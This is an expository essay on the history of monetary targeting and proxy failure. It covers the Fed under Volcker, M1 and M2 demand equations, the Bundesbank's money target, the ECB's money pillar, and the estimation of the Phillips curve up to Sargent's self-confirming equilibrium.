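For most of the 1970s the Fed had money targets but mainly steered the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It kept this rate within a range 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points wide, and when doing so conflicted with meeting the money targets, it usually gave priority to the rate.

Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, with inflation above 10%. That October he persuaded the committee to change its procedure, which Kliesen and Wheelock (2020) describe in *Managing a New Policy Framework*:

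1. The committee chose growth rates for M1 and M2.
2. The staff estimated how many reserves the banks would need for money to grow at those rates, leaving out reserves that banks borrowed from the Fed.
3. The Fed bought and sold securities to supply that amount.
4. The federal funds rate moved as it had to, within a range that ran at first from 11.5% to 15.5%.

If money grew too fast, banks needed more reserves than the Fed was supplying. They had to borrow from the Fed or bid for one another's reserves, which raised the federal funds rate and tended to slow money growth.

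The rate reached nearly 20% in April 1980 and fell below 8% by August. Annual M1 growth was also erratic. It fell from 8.4% in February 1980 to 4.1% in May, and was 11.4% the following April. Part of the swing came from temporary credit controls, which the Fed imposed in March 1980 at the government's request. In 1981, shift-adjusted M1-B was below its target range for most of the year, while M2 was near or above the top of its range.

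Volcker wanted targets mainly to convince people that the Fed was serious about inflation. Healey had adopted targets in Britain for a similar reason, although the Fed went much further in letting interest rates move to meet them. Lawrence Roos, the president of the St. Louis Fed, wanted the committee to hit its targets. Volcker replied to such pressure in October 1980 that the targets "were not exactly written in heaven". Because he was prepared to miss them, the episode is a weaker test of money targeting than it is reputed to be.

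### Too much money

In the 1970s the equations had predicted more money than people held, but in 1982 they predicted too little. M1 velocity fell at an annual rate of 5.5% between the end of 1981 and the start of 1983, which Simpson (1984), in *Changes in the Financial System*, calls unprecedented. His standard demand equation predicted that M1 would grow at an annual rate of 6.7% in the fourth quarter of 1982, but it grew at 15.4%. A St. Louis equation predicted that national spending would grow at 15.6% in that quarter, but it grew at 2.5%. An economist who had lowered the money demand predictions to fit the 1970s would probably have made even larger errors in 1982.

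The economy was in a deep recession, and holding M1 to its target would have meant tightening policy further. On 5 October 1982 the committee decided to give M1 "much less than usual weight". Roos remarked that the plan was to "bury my old friend M1", and he tried to delay it by asking for a study first. Volcker told him that no study could show how M1 would behave in the short run. In November Roos warned of double-digit inflation within a few years if the Fed failed to tighten policy once recovery came. In September 1983 Milton Friedman, the best-known monetarist, predicted that inflation would surge the following year. Inflation stayed far below 10%, and in this case the Fed was better off for ignoring its proxy.

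Simpson thought that NOW accounts explained part of the error. Ordinary NOW accounts paid at most 5.25%, so the cost of keeping money in one was the market interest rate minus 5.25%. If the market rate fell from 13% to 9%, the cost of holding money in a checking account that paid no interest would fall by 31%, while the cost for a NOW account would fall from 7.75% to 3.75%, or by 52%. The larger the share of M1 in NOW accounts, the more people would add to M1 when interest rates fell, as they did sharply in the second half of 1982.

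An equation with this effect built in made smaller errors. For the last quarter of 1982 it underpredicted M1 growth by 6.9 percentage points instead of 8.7, and for the first half of 1983 by about 1.5 points instead of more than 5. In a published comment on Simpson's paper, the economist Alan Blinder asked whether this was just successful curve-fitting. He also wished that Simpson had told Volcker in October 1979 about the danger of money targets.

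Even if the new equation was correct, the removal of interest ceilings on deposits was going to make it outdated. Banks had been allowed to offer Super NOW accounts, which had no interest ceiling, since January 1983, and the ceilings on the remaining NOW accounts were due to end in early 1986. Banks would then move deposit rates roughly in line with market rates, making demand for M1 much less sensitive to market rates. The correct coefficient for that sensitivity would have risen and then fallen within about five years, which is too short a time to estimate it reliably.

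Judd advised the Fed to return to M1 as its main aggregate, though others had given up on it. He argued that if large amounts of savings had moved into M1, demand for it should have jumped after each change in the rules, and he found only small jumps. But the relationship between M1 and spending remained unstable, and the Fed stopped setting a target range for M1 in 1987.

### M2 and P*

The Fed's economists had by then turned to M2. It included most of the accounts that people were moving money into and out of, so a switch from a savings account to a NOW account left it unchanged. In the late 1980s they used it to build a model called P* ("P-star"):

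P* = M2 × V* / Q*

V* is an estimate of the long-run velocity of M2, and Q* is potential output, or what the economy can produce without straining its capacity. P* is the price level that the current amount of money would support in the long run. The model predicts that inflation will rise if P* is above the actual price level and fall if P* is below it. The *New York Times* ran a front-page story about the model in June 1989.

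The model depended on velocity returning to V*. If M2 grows by 1% in a year when potential output grows by 3%, P* falls by 2%. But if M2 is growing slowly only because people are moving savings into assets outside it while spending as before, there is no reason for prices to fall.

In the early 1990s M2 grew much more slowly than the Fed's equations predicted. According to Bernanke, the P* model without adjustment would have forecast falling prices for 1991 and 1992, but consumer prices rose by about 4% in 1991 and 3% in 1992. The staff could correct the forecast by judgement, but they needed other evidence that deflation was unlikely. Once they were overriding the model whenever its forecast looked absurd, M2 added little to what they already knew.

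The Fed kept reporting ranges for M2 and other aggregates because the law required it to, and stopped when the requirement lapsed in 2000. Its staff kept forecasting money but still could not do so reliably. In the last quarter of 2003, M2 shrank at the fastest rate since modern records began in 1959, with no visible effect on prices or spending. Three years later, after data revisions and extensive analysis, much of the fall was still unexplained.

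### What broke the equations?

Bernanke thought Goodhart's law played a small role. He said it probably applied less to the United States than to some other countries because the Fed had not systematically exploited the relationship between money and output or inflation, "except perhaps to a degree in 1979-82."

The dates support him. Goldfeld's equation was already predicting too much money in the first quarter of 1974, before the Fed had announced any annual target. The Fed also gave priority to interest rates for the rest of the decade, so the targets had little effect on what companies and banks could earn.

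In the 1970s, companies and banks responded strategically to the rules on deposit interest rather than to the money targets. Companies that could not earn interest on checking deposits found ways to hold fewer of them. Banks helped, for instance by borrowing a customer's spare balance at the end of the day and paying interest on the loan. This got round the ban on interest, and the bank did not have to hold reserves against the money. The corset produced much the same behaviour in Britain, but nobody had designed the American rules to hit a money target. Most of them dated from the 1930s and became expensive to obey only when inflation pushed up interest rates. Blinder likewise thought that inflation had driven both the private innovations and the decision to relax the rules. Since the Fed had allowed the inflation, its policy contributed to the breakdown, though not through the money targets.

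The velocity break of 1982 is harder to explain, because it came at the end of the only period when the Fed had seriously tried to control money. Gavin and Dewald (1989), in *The Effect of Disinflationary Policies on Monetary Velocity*, argued that the fall in inflation was a cause. Inflation erodes the value of money, so when people expect less inflation, they hold more money for the same amount of spending, which lowers velocity. A central bank that sees money growing quickly at this point may conclude that its policy is too loose when it is working. Simpson calls this the "reentry problem".

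Other economists blamed deregulation. Robert Rasche and Vance Roley had found that inflation did not explain the shift in velocity, while a variable that switched on during the periods of regulatory change did. But as Gavin and Dewald point out, disinflation and deregulation happened in the same years. Such a variable can show when the shift happened but not which of the two caused it.

Gavin and Dewald therefore looked at American data back to 1907 and at 39 countries between 1957 and 1985. They fitted a St. Louis equation to three business cycles at a time, forecast the next cycle, and compared the forecast error with the change in inflation. When inflation fell, the equation tended to predict too much spending. They estimated that when average inflation fell by 10 percentage points from one cycle to the next, annual velocity growth fell by 3 to 5 points. The American evidence covers only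 13 to 15 cycles. The international evidence is more useful because the countries are unlikely to have all deregulated their banks at the same time. But Gavin and Dewald acknowledged that the effect was too small to explain everything that happened to M1 in the 1980s.

If this explanation is right, Lucas's argument fits 1982 better than Goodhart's does. People held more money because they had begun to believe, as Volcker wanted, that inflation would stay down, not because they were avoiding a target.

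Gavin and Dewald's figures allow a rough test of whether targeting was to blame, because they include the monetary base (currency plus bank reserves), for which the Fed set no annual target. In the cycle from late 1980 to late 1982, the errors were unusually large for the base, M1 and M2 alike. From 1983 to 1987, the errors for the base and M2 returned to about 4.3 percentage points, while the error for M1 grew to about 8.6. M1's errors were therefore largest after the Fed had stopped giving it much attention, the opposite of what should happen if targeting were the main cause. M1 was also the aggregate that the new accounts had changed most. Going back to the narrower M1-A would not have helped overall, because its errors were very large in 1980–82.

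### Was money badly measured?

Some economists think that the relationship between money and spending never really broke down, and that the Fed was adding up the wrong things. An ordinary aggregate counts a dollar of cash and a dollar in a savings account equally, though people hold the first to spend and the second partly to earn interest. A Divisia index, which William Barnett proposed for money in 1980 while he was an economist at the Fed, gives each asset its own weight:

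growth of the index = s₁ × growth of asset 1 + s₂ × growth of asset 2 + …

Each weight s is proportional to the amount of the asset people hold times the interest rate they give up by holding it. Suppose people have $100 billion in checking accounts that pay nothing and $100 billion in money market accounts that pay 8%, while an asset that can't be used for payments pays 10%. They give up 10% on the first and 2% on the second, so the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If the money market accounts then grow by 30% and the checking accounts don't grow, the ordinary total rises by 15% but the Divisia index rises by only 5%.

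Michael Belongia and Peter Ireland, who want the Fed to pay attention to money again, summarise their evidence for these indices in the Manhattan Institute's *Money Still Matters*. They repeated a 1992 test in which Bernanke and Blinder found that money added little to forecasts once the federal funds rate was included. When they replaced the ordinary aggregates with Divisia indices, money regained its predictive power, even in the 1980s. This suggests that bad measurement was part of the problem. But the Fed did not base its policy on a Divisia index in any of those years, and Lucas argued that a relationship can forecast well under one policy and fail when policymakers base a new one on it.

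Lucas himself proposed another repair with Nicolini in *On the Stability of Money Demand* (2015), which attributes the apparent instability to the loosening of Regulation Q in the early 1980s. Money market deposit accounts, which regulators authorised in December 1982, paid market interest rates and let customers write a few checks a month. Economists had counted them in M2 but not M1. Lucas and Nicolini modelled currency, checking deposits and these accounts as separate means of payment, and concluded that all three belonged in a new aggregate, NewM1. Its relationship with interest rates and income holds up well from 1915 to 2012.

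NewM1 would have been little use to Volcker. Before December 1982 there were no money market deposit accounts, so NewM1 was the same as M1 and would have given the same forecasts during the missing money of 1974–76 and most of the velocity break. In early 1983 it would have made the errors larger, because M1 was already growing much faster than the equations predicted and NewM1 would have added the money going into the new accounts. A relationship that holds over a century can be far off for several years at a time, and the Fed had to decide on policy every few weeks.

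Economists have also tried other ways to recover a stable money demand relationship. Teles and Zhou (2005), in *A stable money demand*, preferred MZM, or "money zero maturity", for the years after about 1980. MZM is M2 minus small time deposits plus institutional money market funds. *A granular investigation on the stability of money demand* reports that Choi and Jung kept the ordinary aggregates and found two breaks between 1959 and 2000, with a stable response to interest rates within each period. A statistician can locate such breaks with forty years of data, but an economist in 1975 or 1982 had seen only a few unusual quarters and could not know whether they marked a new period or a temporary disturbance.

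Interest in money as a guide to inflation revived after 2020. American M2 grew by more than a quarter in the year to February 2021, and inflation reached 9% in mid-2022, so M2 would have been a useful warning. But its strong signals in the early 1990s and in 2003 had been wrong. The pandemic also brought large government payments and shortages of goods, so it is hard to say how much of the inflation came from the extra money.

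Of these repairs, Divisia is the one the Fed could most plausibly have used at the time, because Barnett had published the method before the velocity break. But in 1982 the Fed would have had to choose it over M2, shift-adjusted M1-B and the San Francisco Fed's version of M1 demand, all of which had competent defenders. It would also have had to choose without the thirty years of data that later made Divisia look good. If the Fed had then used it to guide policy, banks would have had a reason to design accounts around it, as they had around the old rules.

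## Germany's money target, 1974–1998

The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, kept a money target for 24 years, while Britain and the United States abandoned theirs, and German inflation was among the lowest in the world. It announced its first target in December 1974, for 1975. Its last was for 1998, after which the European Central Bank (ECB) took over. The Bundesbank seems to have steered by a proxy, money growth, for all that time without the proxy failing.

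Until March 1973 the Bundesbank had to buy dollars with new marks to hold the mark's exchange rate against the dollar, so it could not control the money supply. Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues (2009) report in *Opting out of the great inflation* that once the mark floated, the Bundesbank at first urged unions and employers to hold wages down without committing itself to a figure, and they largely ignored it. Wages rose rapidly in 1974, and unemployment and inflation went up. The Bundesbank then wanted to publish a number from which wage bargainers could work out how much inflation it would allow.

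### How the Bundesbank set the target

The Bundesbank put the identity linking money, velocity and spending into growth rates:

money growth target = inflation norm + growth of potential output − trend change in velocity

The inflation norm was the most inflation the Bundesbank would accept. For 1975 it was 4.5%, which the bank called "unavoidable" because earlier price rises had affected wages and contracts. By the mid-1980s it was 2%.

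For 1994 the norm was 2% and the Bundesbank expected potential output to grow by 2.5%. Velocity had been falling by about 1% a year. Subtracting a fall of 1% adds a point, so the sum was

2 + 2.5 − (−1) = 5.5

The Bundesbank announced a target range of 4–6% for money growth in 1994. Money grew by 5.7% between the last quarter of 1993 and the last quarter of 1994, which was within the range. But the average money stock in 1994 was 9% larger than in 1993, which would have been well above the range if the target had been measured that way. Money must have grown very quickly early in the year and then stalled.

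The Bundesbank could refit the formula to some extent. It assumed that velocity had no trend for most of the 1980s, that it fell by 0.5% a year from 1988, and that it fell by 1% a year from 1993.

The Bundesbank also changed its definition of money. Until 1987 it targeted the "central bank money stock", in which cash counted in full, while 100 marks in a checking account counted as 16.6 marks and 100 marks in a savings account as 8.1. The deposit weights were the shares that banks had to hold as reserves in January 1974. The aggregate resembled the Divisia index, but its weights were fixed and cash dominated. In 1987, when interest rates were low, people held much more cash and the aggregate overshot its target. The Bundesbank switched to M3 the next year. Bernanke and Mihov (1996), in *What Does the Bundesbank Target?*, point out that inflation was below its norm at the time, so defending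 a target for the old aggregate would have required tighter policy that inflation did not justify.

### Hits and misses

Beyer and colleagues count 11 misses in 24 years, ten of them overshoots. They count 1980 and 1981 as hits, although money growth ended both years below the range. The table lists some of the widest misses.

| Year | Target for money growth | Actual money growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
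| 1978 | 8 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| 1986 | 3.5–5.5 | 7.7 | −0.2 |
| 1987 | 3–6 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| 1992 | 3.5–5.5 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| 1995 | 4–6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1996 | 4–7 | 8.1 | 1.4 |

*Percent. The 1978 figures for money compare annual averages, and the others compare fourth quarters.*

Fast money growth coincided with high inflation only in 1992. The first four years of targeting are even harder to reconcile with the view that the target explains Germany's success. Money grew faster than the Bundesbank intended in each of those years, while inflation fell from 5.9% to 2.7%.

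Germany nevertheless did well on its final goal, low inflation. From 1960 to 1998 inflation averaged 3.1% a year, against 4.4% in the United States and 6.5% in Britain. The gap with the United States opened after the mark floated. American inflation was slightly lower than German inflation in the 1960s, but between 1974 and 1989 prices rose 72% in Germany and 181% in the United States.

The target was only one of several differences between these countries. Germans had lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923 and most of them again in the currency reform of 1948. A 1957 law made the Bundesbank independent of the government, while British ministers set interest rates until 1997. An independent bank with that much public support might have kept inflation low with any reasonable strategy.

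### What the Bundesbank responded to

Bernanke and Mihov asked what the Bundesbank would do if money grew faster than expected but its inflation forecast stayed the same. A bank that was targeting money would raise interest rates, while one that used money growth only to forecast inflation would leave them unchanged.

They tested this with vector autoregressions, which are sets of equations that predict each variable from the past values of all of them. There were two steps:

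1. They used monthly data to construct forecasts of inflation and money growth a year ahead.
2. They estimated how surprises in those forecasts affected the Lombard rate, one of the rates at which the Bundesbank lent to banks.

Surprises in the inflation forecast accounted for 58.2% of the unpredictable movement in the Lombard rate over two years, and surprises in the money forecast accounted for 2.5%. Most of the rest came from movements in the rate that neither forecast explained. Money had a small, statistically significant effect on the Lombard rate, but the effect was no longer significant when Bernanke and Mihov used a market interest rate instead. They concluded that the Bundesbank was much closer to targeting inflation, as several other central banks had begun to do openly in the 1990s.

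Bernanke and Mihov found that money growth helped to forecast inflation, so it could still affect the Bundesbank's interest rates through the inflation forecast. Their test measures only whether the bank cared about money growth beyond its use in that forecast.

The annual figures fit their conclusion. From 1975 to 1990, money growth tended to be about 0.9 percentage points lower relative to its target for each point by which inflation exceeded its norm. The Bundesbank tightened policy when inflation was too high, even if money was already on target, and let money overshoot when inflation was too low. In 1986 and 1987, for example, when the rising mark was holding prices down and weakening the economy, the Bundesbank cut interest rates even though money was growing too fast.

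Clarida and Gertler (1997), in *How the Bundesbank Conducts Monetary Policy*, reached a similar view by a different method. They built a larger set of equations from eight monthly series covering the German economy, commodity prices and American interest rates between 1974 and 1993. Because interest rates and money affect each other, they had to separate the bank's decisions from the public's. They assumed that within a month the bank could react only to figures it already had, such as exchange rates and the money stock, because data on output and prices arrived later.

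If people want to hold more money and the central bank sticks to its money target, interest rates have to rise. Clarida and Gertler found that in Germany such shifts significantly affected only the amount of money people held, not interest rates or anything else. The Bundesbank supplied the extra money. Clarida and Gertler thought the Bundesbank's policy since 1973 had been reasonably similar to the Fed's under Alan Greenspan, who became chairman in 1987.

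### German money demand

The Bundesbank's critics could not point to a German equivalent of the missing money. An earlier study by Beyer found that demand for M3 had a stable long-run relationship with its determinants from 1975 to 1994. Actual money holdings moved away from the level the equation predicted but tended to return to it.

Deviations from the long-run relationship could move a long way before they reversed. Changes in these deviations had a standard deviation of 4.6%, compared with 3.5% for annual money growth itself. The target ranges were only two or three percentage points wide, so a stable long-run relationship was little help in judging a single year's money growth.

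Other economists have also found stable long-run demand for M1 in the United States from 1960 to 1988 and in Britain from 1963 to 1989. Both periods include the failures of the 1970s and 1980s, so this kind of long-run stability can't explain why Germany was different.

German unification in 1990 was a harder test. East Germans exchanged their money for Deutsche marks, which raised the West German money supply by about 15%. An increase of about 10% would have been appropriate, based on estimates of the East German economy's size. Inflation in western Germany rose above 4% in the second half of 1991. The Bundesbank kept its 2% norm, lowered the 1991 target range from 4–6% to 3–5%, and raised short-term interest rates above 9%. Inflation came down, but West German industrial production fell by 15% between January 1992 and September 1993. High German rates also helped break up Europe's system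 of linked exchange rates in September 1992, when Britain and others would not match them.

Clarida and Gertler cite two 1994 studies, based on only a few years of data, which argued that unification had not disrupted the relationship between M3 and national spending. By then German banks were also introducing products like those that had destabilized M2 in the United States, and Clarida and Gertler expected the Bundesbank to switch aggregates again if M3 became unstable. M3 growth was erratic, at 2.1% in 1995 and 8.1% in 1996, while inflation barely changed. The Bundesbank kept M3 until the target ended, so it is unknown how much longer M3 would have remained usable.

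### Why did the target last?

German money demand may have stayed stable because the target, unlike Britain's corset, gave banks little to evade. The Bundesbank influenced money through interest rates and often let it overshoot the target, and a German bank gained nothing from the target by relabelling a deposit. If so, Germany is a weak counterexample to Goodhart's law, because the Bundesbank put little pressure on the money demand relationship. But the Fed also gave its money targets low priority in the 1970s, and its money demand equation still failed. Loose enforcement can explain why the target didn't destabilize German money demand, but not why other causes didn't.

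The history of bank regulation offers a more promising explanation. The British and American equations failed after rules on deposit interest changed, or after high interest rates made the old rules worth avoiding. Germany had freed its deposit rates in 1967, so the disruption from that change was probably mostly over before the first target. The Bundesbank gave a similar explanation in 1995, when it said that other central banks had given up money targets "not by choice but rather of necessity", because upheaval in their financial markets had made the old relationships unstable.

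Low inflation probably helped too. It kept interest rates lower than in most countries, so Germans had less reason to find new ways of avoiding accounts that paid little. If so, causation ran partly from low inflation to stable money demand, the reverse of what monetarists would expect. The evidence for either point is mostly based on timing, though, and the new products of the 1990s suggest that Germany had only postponed some innovation.

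Beyer and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the target worked as a public commitment. One of them, Otmar Issing, had been the Bundesbank's chief economist, so they were partly judging his work. The Bundesbank could miss its target, but then had to explain publicly why the miss did not threaten price stability. This made it harder for the bank to let inflation drift up unnoticed.

They support this with a model of a central bank that decides its interest rate afresh each time. Such a bank does worse than one that can commit in advance, because people doubt that it will follow through. A money target ties its current decision partly to past ones, which makes its behaviour more predictable. In simulations by the economist Ulf Söderström, a money target closed about 80% of the gap in performance between the two. Money in his model neither helps predict inflation nor affects it, so a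 proxy could be useful even if it contained no information about the final goal.

That result comes from a model, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Beyer and colleagues estimated how much short-term interest rates eventually rose for each extra percentage point of expected inflation. The figure needs to be above 1, because below that, interest rates rise less than expected inflation and borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. It was 1.7 in Germany from 1975 to 1998. In the 1970s it was between 0.6 and 1.1 in the United States, depending on how they measured expectations, and close to zero in Britain. But a central bank evidently didn't need a money target to respond firmly to inflation. After 1983 the figure was about 1.5 in Britain and at least 2 in the United States, although money targets mattered little in either country for most of that time.

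If wage bargainers had fully believed the Bundesbank, Germany should also have lost little output when it reduced inflation. Clarida and Gertler cite the economist Laurence Ball's finding that Germany lost more output than the United States for each point of inflation it removed. They suggest that the Bundesbank's reputation may have been weaker in 1979 than it later became, because it had been fairly lenient for the previous four years. It may also be harder to reduce inflation from 6% to 2% than from 10% to 6%.

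Commitment is still the best explanation of why the Bundesbank kept announcing a target it missed nearly half the time, but it doesn't explain why money demand stayed stable. That was probably due more to early deregulation and low inflation. A central bank that copied the target in a country with tightly regulated banks and high inflation, such as Britain in 1976, could not have expected the same result.

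### The European Central Bank's money pillar

The ECB had to decide how much of the Bundesbank's approach to keep. Bernanke and Mihov had warned that velocity was likely to be very unstable in the early years of the monetary union. In 1998 the ECB chose a compromise, making money one of two "pillars" of its analysis, alongside a broader assessment of the economy. It calculated a reference value of 4.5% for M3 growth in much the same way as the Bundesbank had, but did not commit itself to steering M3 towards it. In 2003 it reduced money to a cross-check on the broader assessment.

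At an ECB conference in November 2006, Michael Woodford argued that a central bank didn't need a separate analysis of money and could practically ignore money in setting policy. In his 2007 lecture, Goodhart accepted the case against a separate analysis but thought that ignoring money went too far. The standard model Woodford used assumes that everyone repays their debts, so banks have no role in it. In practice, many households and small firms can borrow only from a bank, and spending changes when banks become more or less willing to lend. Goodhart thought that the growth of bank lending might be even more important than broad money.

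He also thought money growth could help central banks respond to asset prices. A central bank can rarely be sure that house prices in Spain, for example, are too high, but it can respond to rapid M3 growth across the euro area without making that judgement. He gave the lecture in February 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began. The crisis supported his concern about banks but did little to restore M3 as a guide to inflation.

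In its 2021 strategy review, the ECB combined the two pillars into a single assessment. It now studies money and credit mainly to see how its policy reaches borrowers and whether financial risks are building up. Its 2025 strategy assessment kept that arrangement.

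## The Phillips curve and American inflation, 1960–1982

Two fitted relationships that American policymakers used, the M1 equation and the Phillips curve, stopped holding in the 1970s. The Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, is the better test of refitting because economists re-estimated it repeatedly while governments acted on it, and because workers and employers had good reason to adapt to those governments' policies.

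### The menu of 1960

A. W. Phillips published the original curve in 1958, using British wages and unemployment since 1861. Gordon (2011), in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, gives the equation that Phillips fitted to the years 1861–1913:

wage growth = −0.90 + 9.64 × U^(−1.39)

U is the unemployment rate in percent. At 2.5% unemployment the equation predicts that wages will grow by 1.8% a year, and at 5% it predicts almost no growth. It matched later wage growth closely, except in 1951 and 1952, when import prices were rising fast.

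In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, the MIT economists Samuelson and Solow (1960) looked for the same relation in American data. At first they saw "points all over the place." They found a pattern after excluding the years 1933–41 and the start of the First World War, though it had shifted over time. Early in the century and in the 1920s, wages had stopped rising when unemployment was 4 or 5%, but after 1946 unemployment seemed to have to reach about 8% before they did.

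They then drew a rough curve for prices. Stable prices would require unemployment of about 5½%, and unemployment of 3% would mean inflation of about 4½% a year. They called this a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability.

They also warned that these were guesses about the next few years, and that policy itself might shift the curve. Several years of high unemployment might improve the menu by lowering people's expectations of inflation, but might also worsen it by leaving more people permanently out of work. Gordon criticizes them for not working through the opposite case, in which unemployment stays low and people come to expect the inflation that goes with it.

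In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, Forder reviewed what economists wrote in the 1960s about Samuelson and Solow's paper and found that they did not read it as advocating inflation. Many writers of histories have nevertheless blamed the paper for persuading governments to accept higher inflation in order to raise employment.

The government did move along the curve, though. President Kennedy's economic advisers, including Solow, argued that the previous administration had accepted too much unemployment. Congress cut taxes in 1964 and 1965, and spending on the Vietnam War added to demand. Unemployment stayed below 4% from 1966 to 1970, while inflation rose from less than 2% in 1963 to 5.5% in 1970. According to the 1960 menu, even 4½% inflation should have brought unemployment down to 3%, but unemployment never fell that low in those years.

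### Phelps and Friedman

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that the menu could not last. Workers and employers care about what wages will buy, so once they expect inflation they add it to the wages they agree. In symbols,

inflation = expected inflation − γ × (U − U*)

U* is the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation stays steady, and γ measures how strongly low unemployment pushes prices up.

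Suppose U* is 5.5%, γ is 0.5, and the government holds unemployment at 4.5%. If people expect no inflation, inflation in the first year is 0.5%. If they then expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, it is 1% in the second year, and by the tenth year it is 5% and still rising. As soon as the government stops inflation from rising, unemployment goes back to 5.5%.

Phelps treated the problem as a choice over time, in which lower unemployment today means higher expected inflation later. In his model, a government that cares as much about the future as about the present eventually brings inflation down to zero. Friedman thought nobody could measure the natural rate well enough to aim for it, and wanted the central bank to keep the money supply growing at a constant rate.

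### Adding up the coefficients

Solow and another of Kennedy's advisers, James Tobin, turned the argument into a statistical test. Nobody could observe expected inflation directly, so they assumed that people expect a weighted average of past inflation rates, with weights that sum to one. They could then estimate

inflation = s × (weighted average of past inflation) − γ × U + other terms

An economist can estimate a separate coefficient for each past year and add them up to get s. If s is 1, all expected inflation feeds into new inflation, and Phelps and Friedman are right. If s is below 1, a permanent one-point cut in unemployment leads to rounds of wage and price increases, each smaller than the last, until inflation settles γ/(1 − s) points higher.

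Testing this hypothesis was a main purpose of *The Recent Acceleration of Inflation* (Gordon, 1970), by Robert Gordon, a former student of Solow's who later wrote the history cited above. *Robert J. Gordon and the introduction of the natural rate hypothesis* (Goutsmedt and Rubin, 2018) traces how his estimates changed. The last column below shows the formula's results with γ at 0.5, assuming that prices rise as fast as wages.

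| Estimate | s | Lasting rise in inflation from one point less unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, 1969 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gordon, 1970 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Gordon, 1971 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Phelps and Friedman's prediction | 1 | no limit |

In 1970 Solow commented that "the accelerationist idea of inflation gets essentially no support from the data". Gordon's estimate of 0.6 a year later was still significantly below 1, but it was imprecise, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9. At 0.3, keeping unemployment one point lower would raise inflation by a lasting 0.7 points, and at 0.9 it would raise it by 5 points. A government could reasonably accept the first increase and refuse the second, so even on its own terms the test did not settle much for policy.

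Gordon accepted the natural rate after 1973, though according to Goutsmedt and Rubin none of his estimates had yet come close to 1. They attribute the change partly to Friedman's influence and partly to Gordon's finding that he could accept the natural rate and still support active policy against recessions. Sargent reports in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* that Gordon's estimates approached the natural-rate prediction as he added data, and that other economists using the same test could no longer reject that prediction.

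### What was wrong with the test

Thomas Sargent had already objected in 1971 that the test was faulty. Solow and Tobin had argued that the weights should sum to one because, if inflation jumped from zero to 1% and stayed there forever, people who eventually noticed would have to expect 1%. Sargent replied that actual inflation had never behaved like this.

Suppose instead that only 30% of inflation carries over into the next year. Sensible people will expect 0.3 times last year's inflation, and they may add all of that to their wages. An economist who runs the test will find that s is 0.3 and reject Phelps and Friedman, even though the example assumes they are right. Like ρ in the earlier wage example, the 0.3 describes only how inflation behaves under the current policy.

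This may explain why s was low in data from the 1950s and early 1960s, when inflation tended to fade, and rose once policy let inflation persist. Refitting the model showed the change, but only after policy based on the old estimate had helped cause it. The low estimates of 1969 and 1970 were not evidence that a government could keep unemployment below the natural rate.

In his own version of the test, Sargent first estimated how inflation had behaved and then assumed that people forecast it accordingly. With postwar American data, he could not reject the natural-rate hypothesis for price inflation, but the results for wages and the money supply were ambiguous.

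He also found that two models fit data from a single policy regime equally well. In one, any change in money affects output, and in the other only unexpected changes do. The central bank should respond to recessions if the first model is right, but a predictable response achieves nothing if the second is. Better estimation and more data from the same regime can't show which model is right, because both make the same forecasts until the policy changes.

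### A government that keeps refitting

In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), Sargent asked whether refitting alone could have led the Federal Reserve to bring inflation down. The usual account is that economists discovered the natural rate, central bankers eventually accepted it, and inflation fell. Sargent and Söderström (2000), in *The conquest of American inflation*, a summary of the book, sets out an alternative in which policymakers never learn the correct theory. They fit a Phillips curve, leave out expected inflation, and ignore Lucas's warning. The model works like this:

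1. The government fits a curve to past inflation and unemployment.
2. It picks the inflation rate that looks best on that curve.
3. People understand how the government chooses and expect roughly that inflation rate, though random shocks still cause small surprises.
4. The government adds the new figures and fits the curve again.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants both inflation and unemployment close to zero, so it minimises the sum of their squares. It starts with data from a time when people expected no inflation. For simplicity, each new fit uses only the latest data.

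| Fitted curve for unemployment | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment it predicts | Average unemployment it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − inflation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7.5 − inflation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 8.75 − inflation | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 − inflation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unemployment stays at 5% on average because people expect the higher inflation. The small surprises still move inflation and unemployment in opposite directions, so each time the government re-estimates the curve, it gets the same slope but a higher curve. After several rounds, the government chooses 5% inflation, predicts 5% unemployment and gets it, so it has no reason to change its estimate.

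Sargent calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The government's beliefs match the data that its own policy produces but can be wrong about policies it hasn't tried. Here the fitted curve predicts that zero inflation would bring 10% unemployment, but unemployment would be 5% once people expected zero inflation. In Sargent's (2008) general definition, people forecast correctly what they see often and may be wrong about what they rarely see.

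The curve is therefore a stable point, but the optimal point is zero inflation. More data of the same kind will not help, because expected inflation moves too little for the government to see its effect. Sargent and Söderström call this an "experimentation trap".

The result depends on the government wanting unemployment below the natural rate. It also depends on which variable the government predicts from the other, a choice that looks purely technical. In their simulations, inflation settles at about 5% if the government predicts unemployment from inflation, and at about 10% if it predicts inflation from unemployment, as most American economists did. Because unemployment also moves for reasons unrelated to inflation, the second method makes the estimated curve too flat, and the government thinks it can reduce unemployment with little extra inflation.

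### Escapes

If the government gives all past data equal weight, the model settles at the self-confirming equilibrium and stays there. A government that suspects the curve is shifting will give recent data more weight. For example, it might reduce each observation's weight by 1% a month, which halves the weight after about six years. This seems prudent, though it makes the estimates sensitive to a run of unusual months.

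Suppose that, by chance, unemployment moves less than usual when inflation surprises people, so the estimated effect of inflation on unemployment falls from 1 to 0.5. The fitted curve becomes 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation, and the government's best choice is now 3% inflation. Because people understand the government's rule, they expect the cut, and unemployment stays at about 5%. The data now include periods of 5% and 3% inflation with about the same unemployment. When the government refits the curve, inflation seems to have even less effect on unemployment, so it cuts inflation again. Before long the estimated trade-off disappears, and the government chooses zero inflation.

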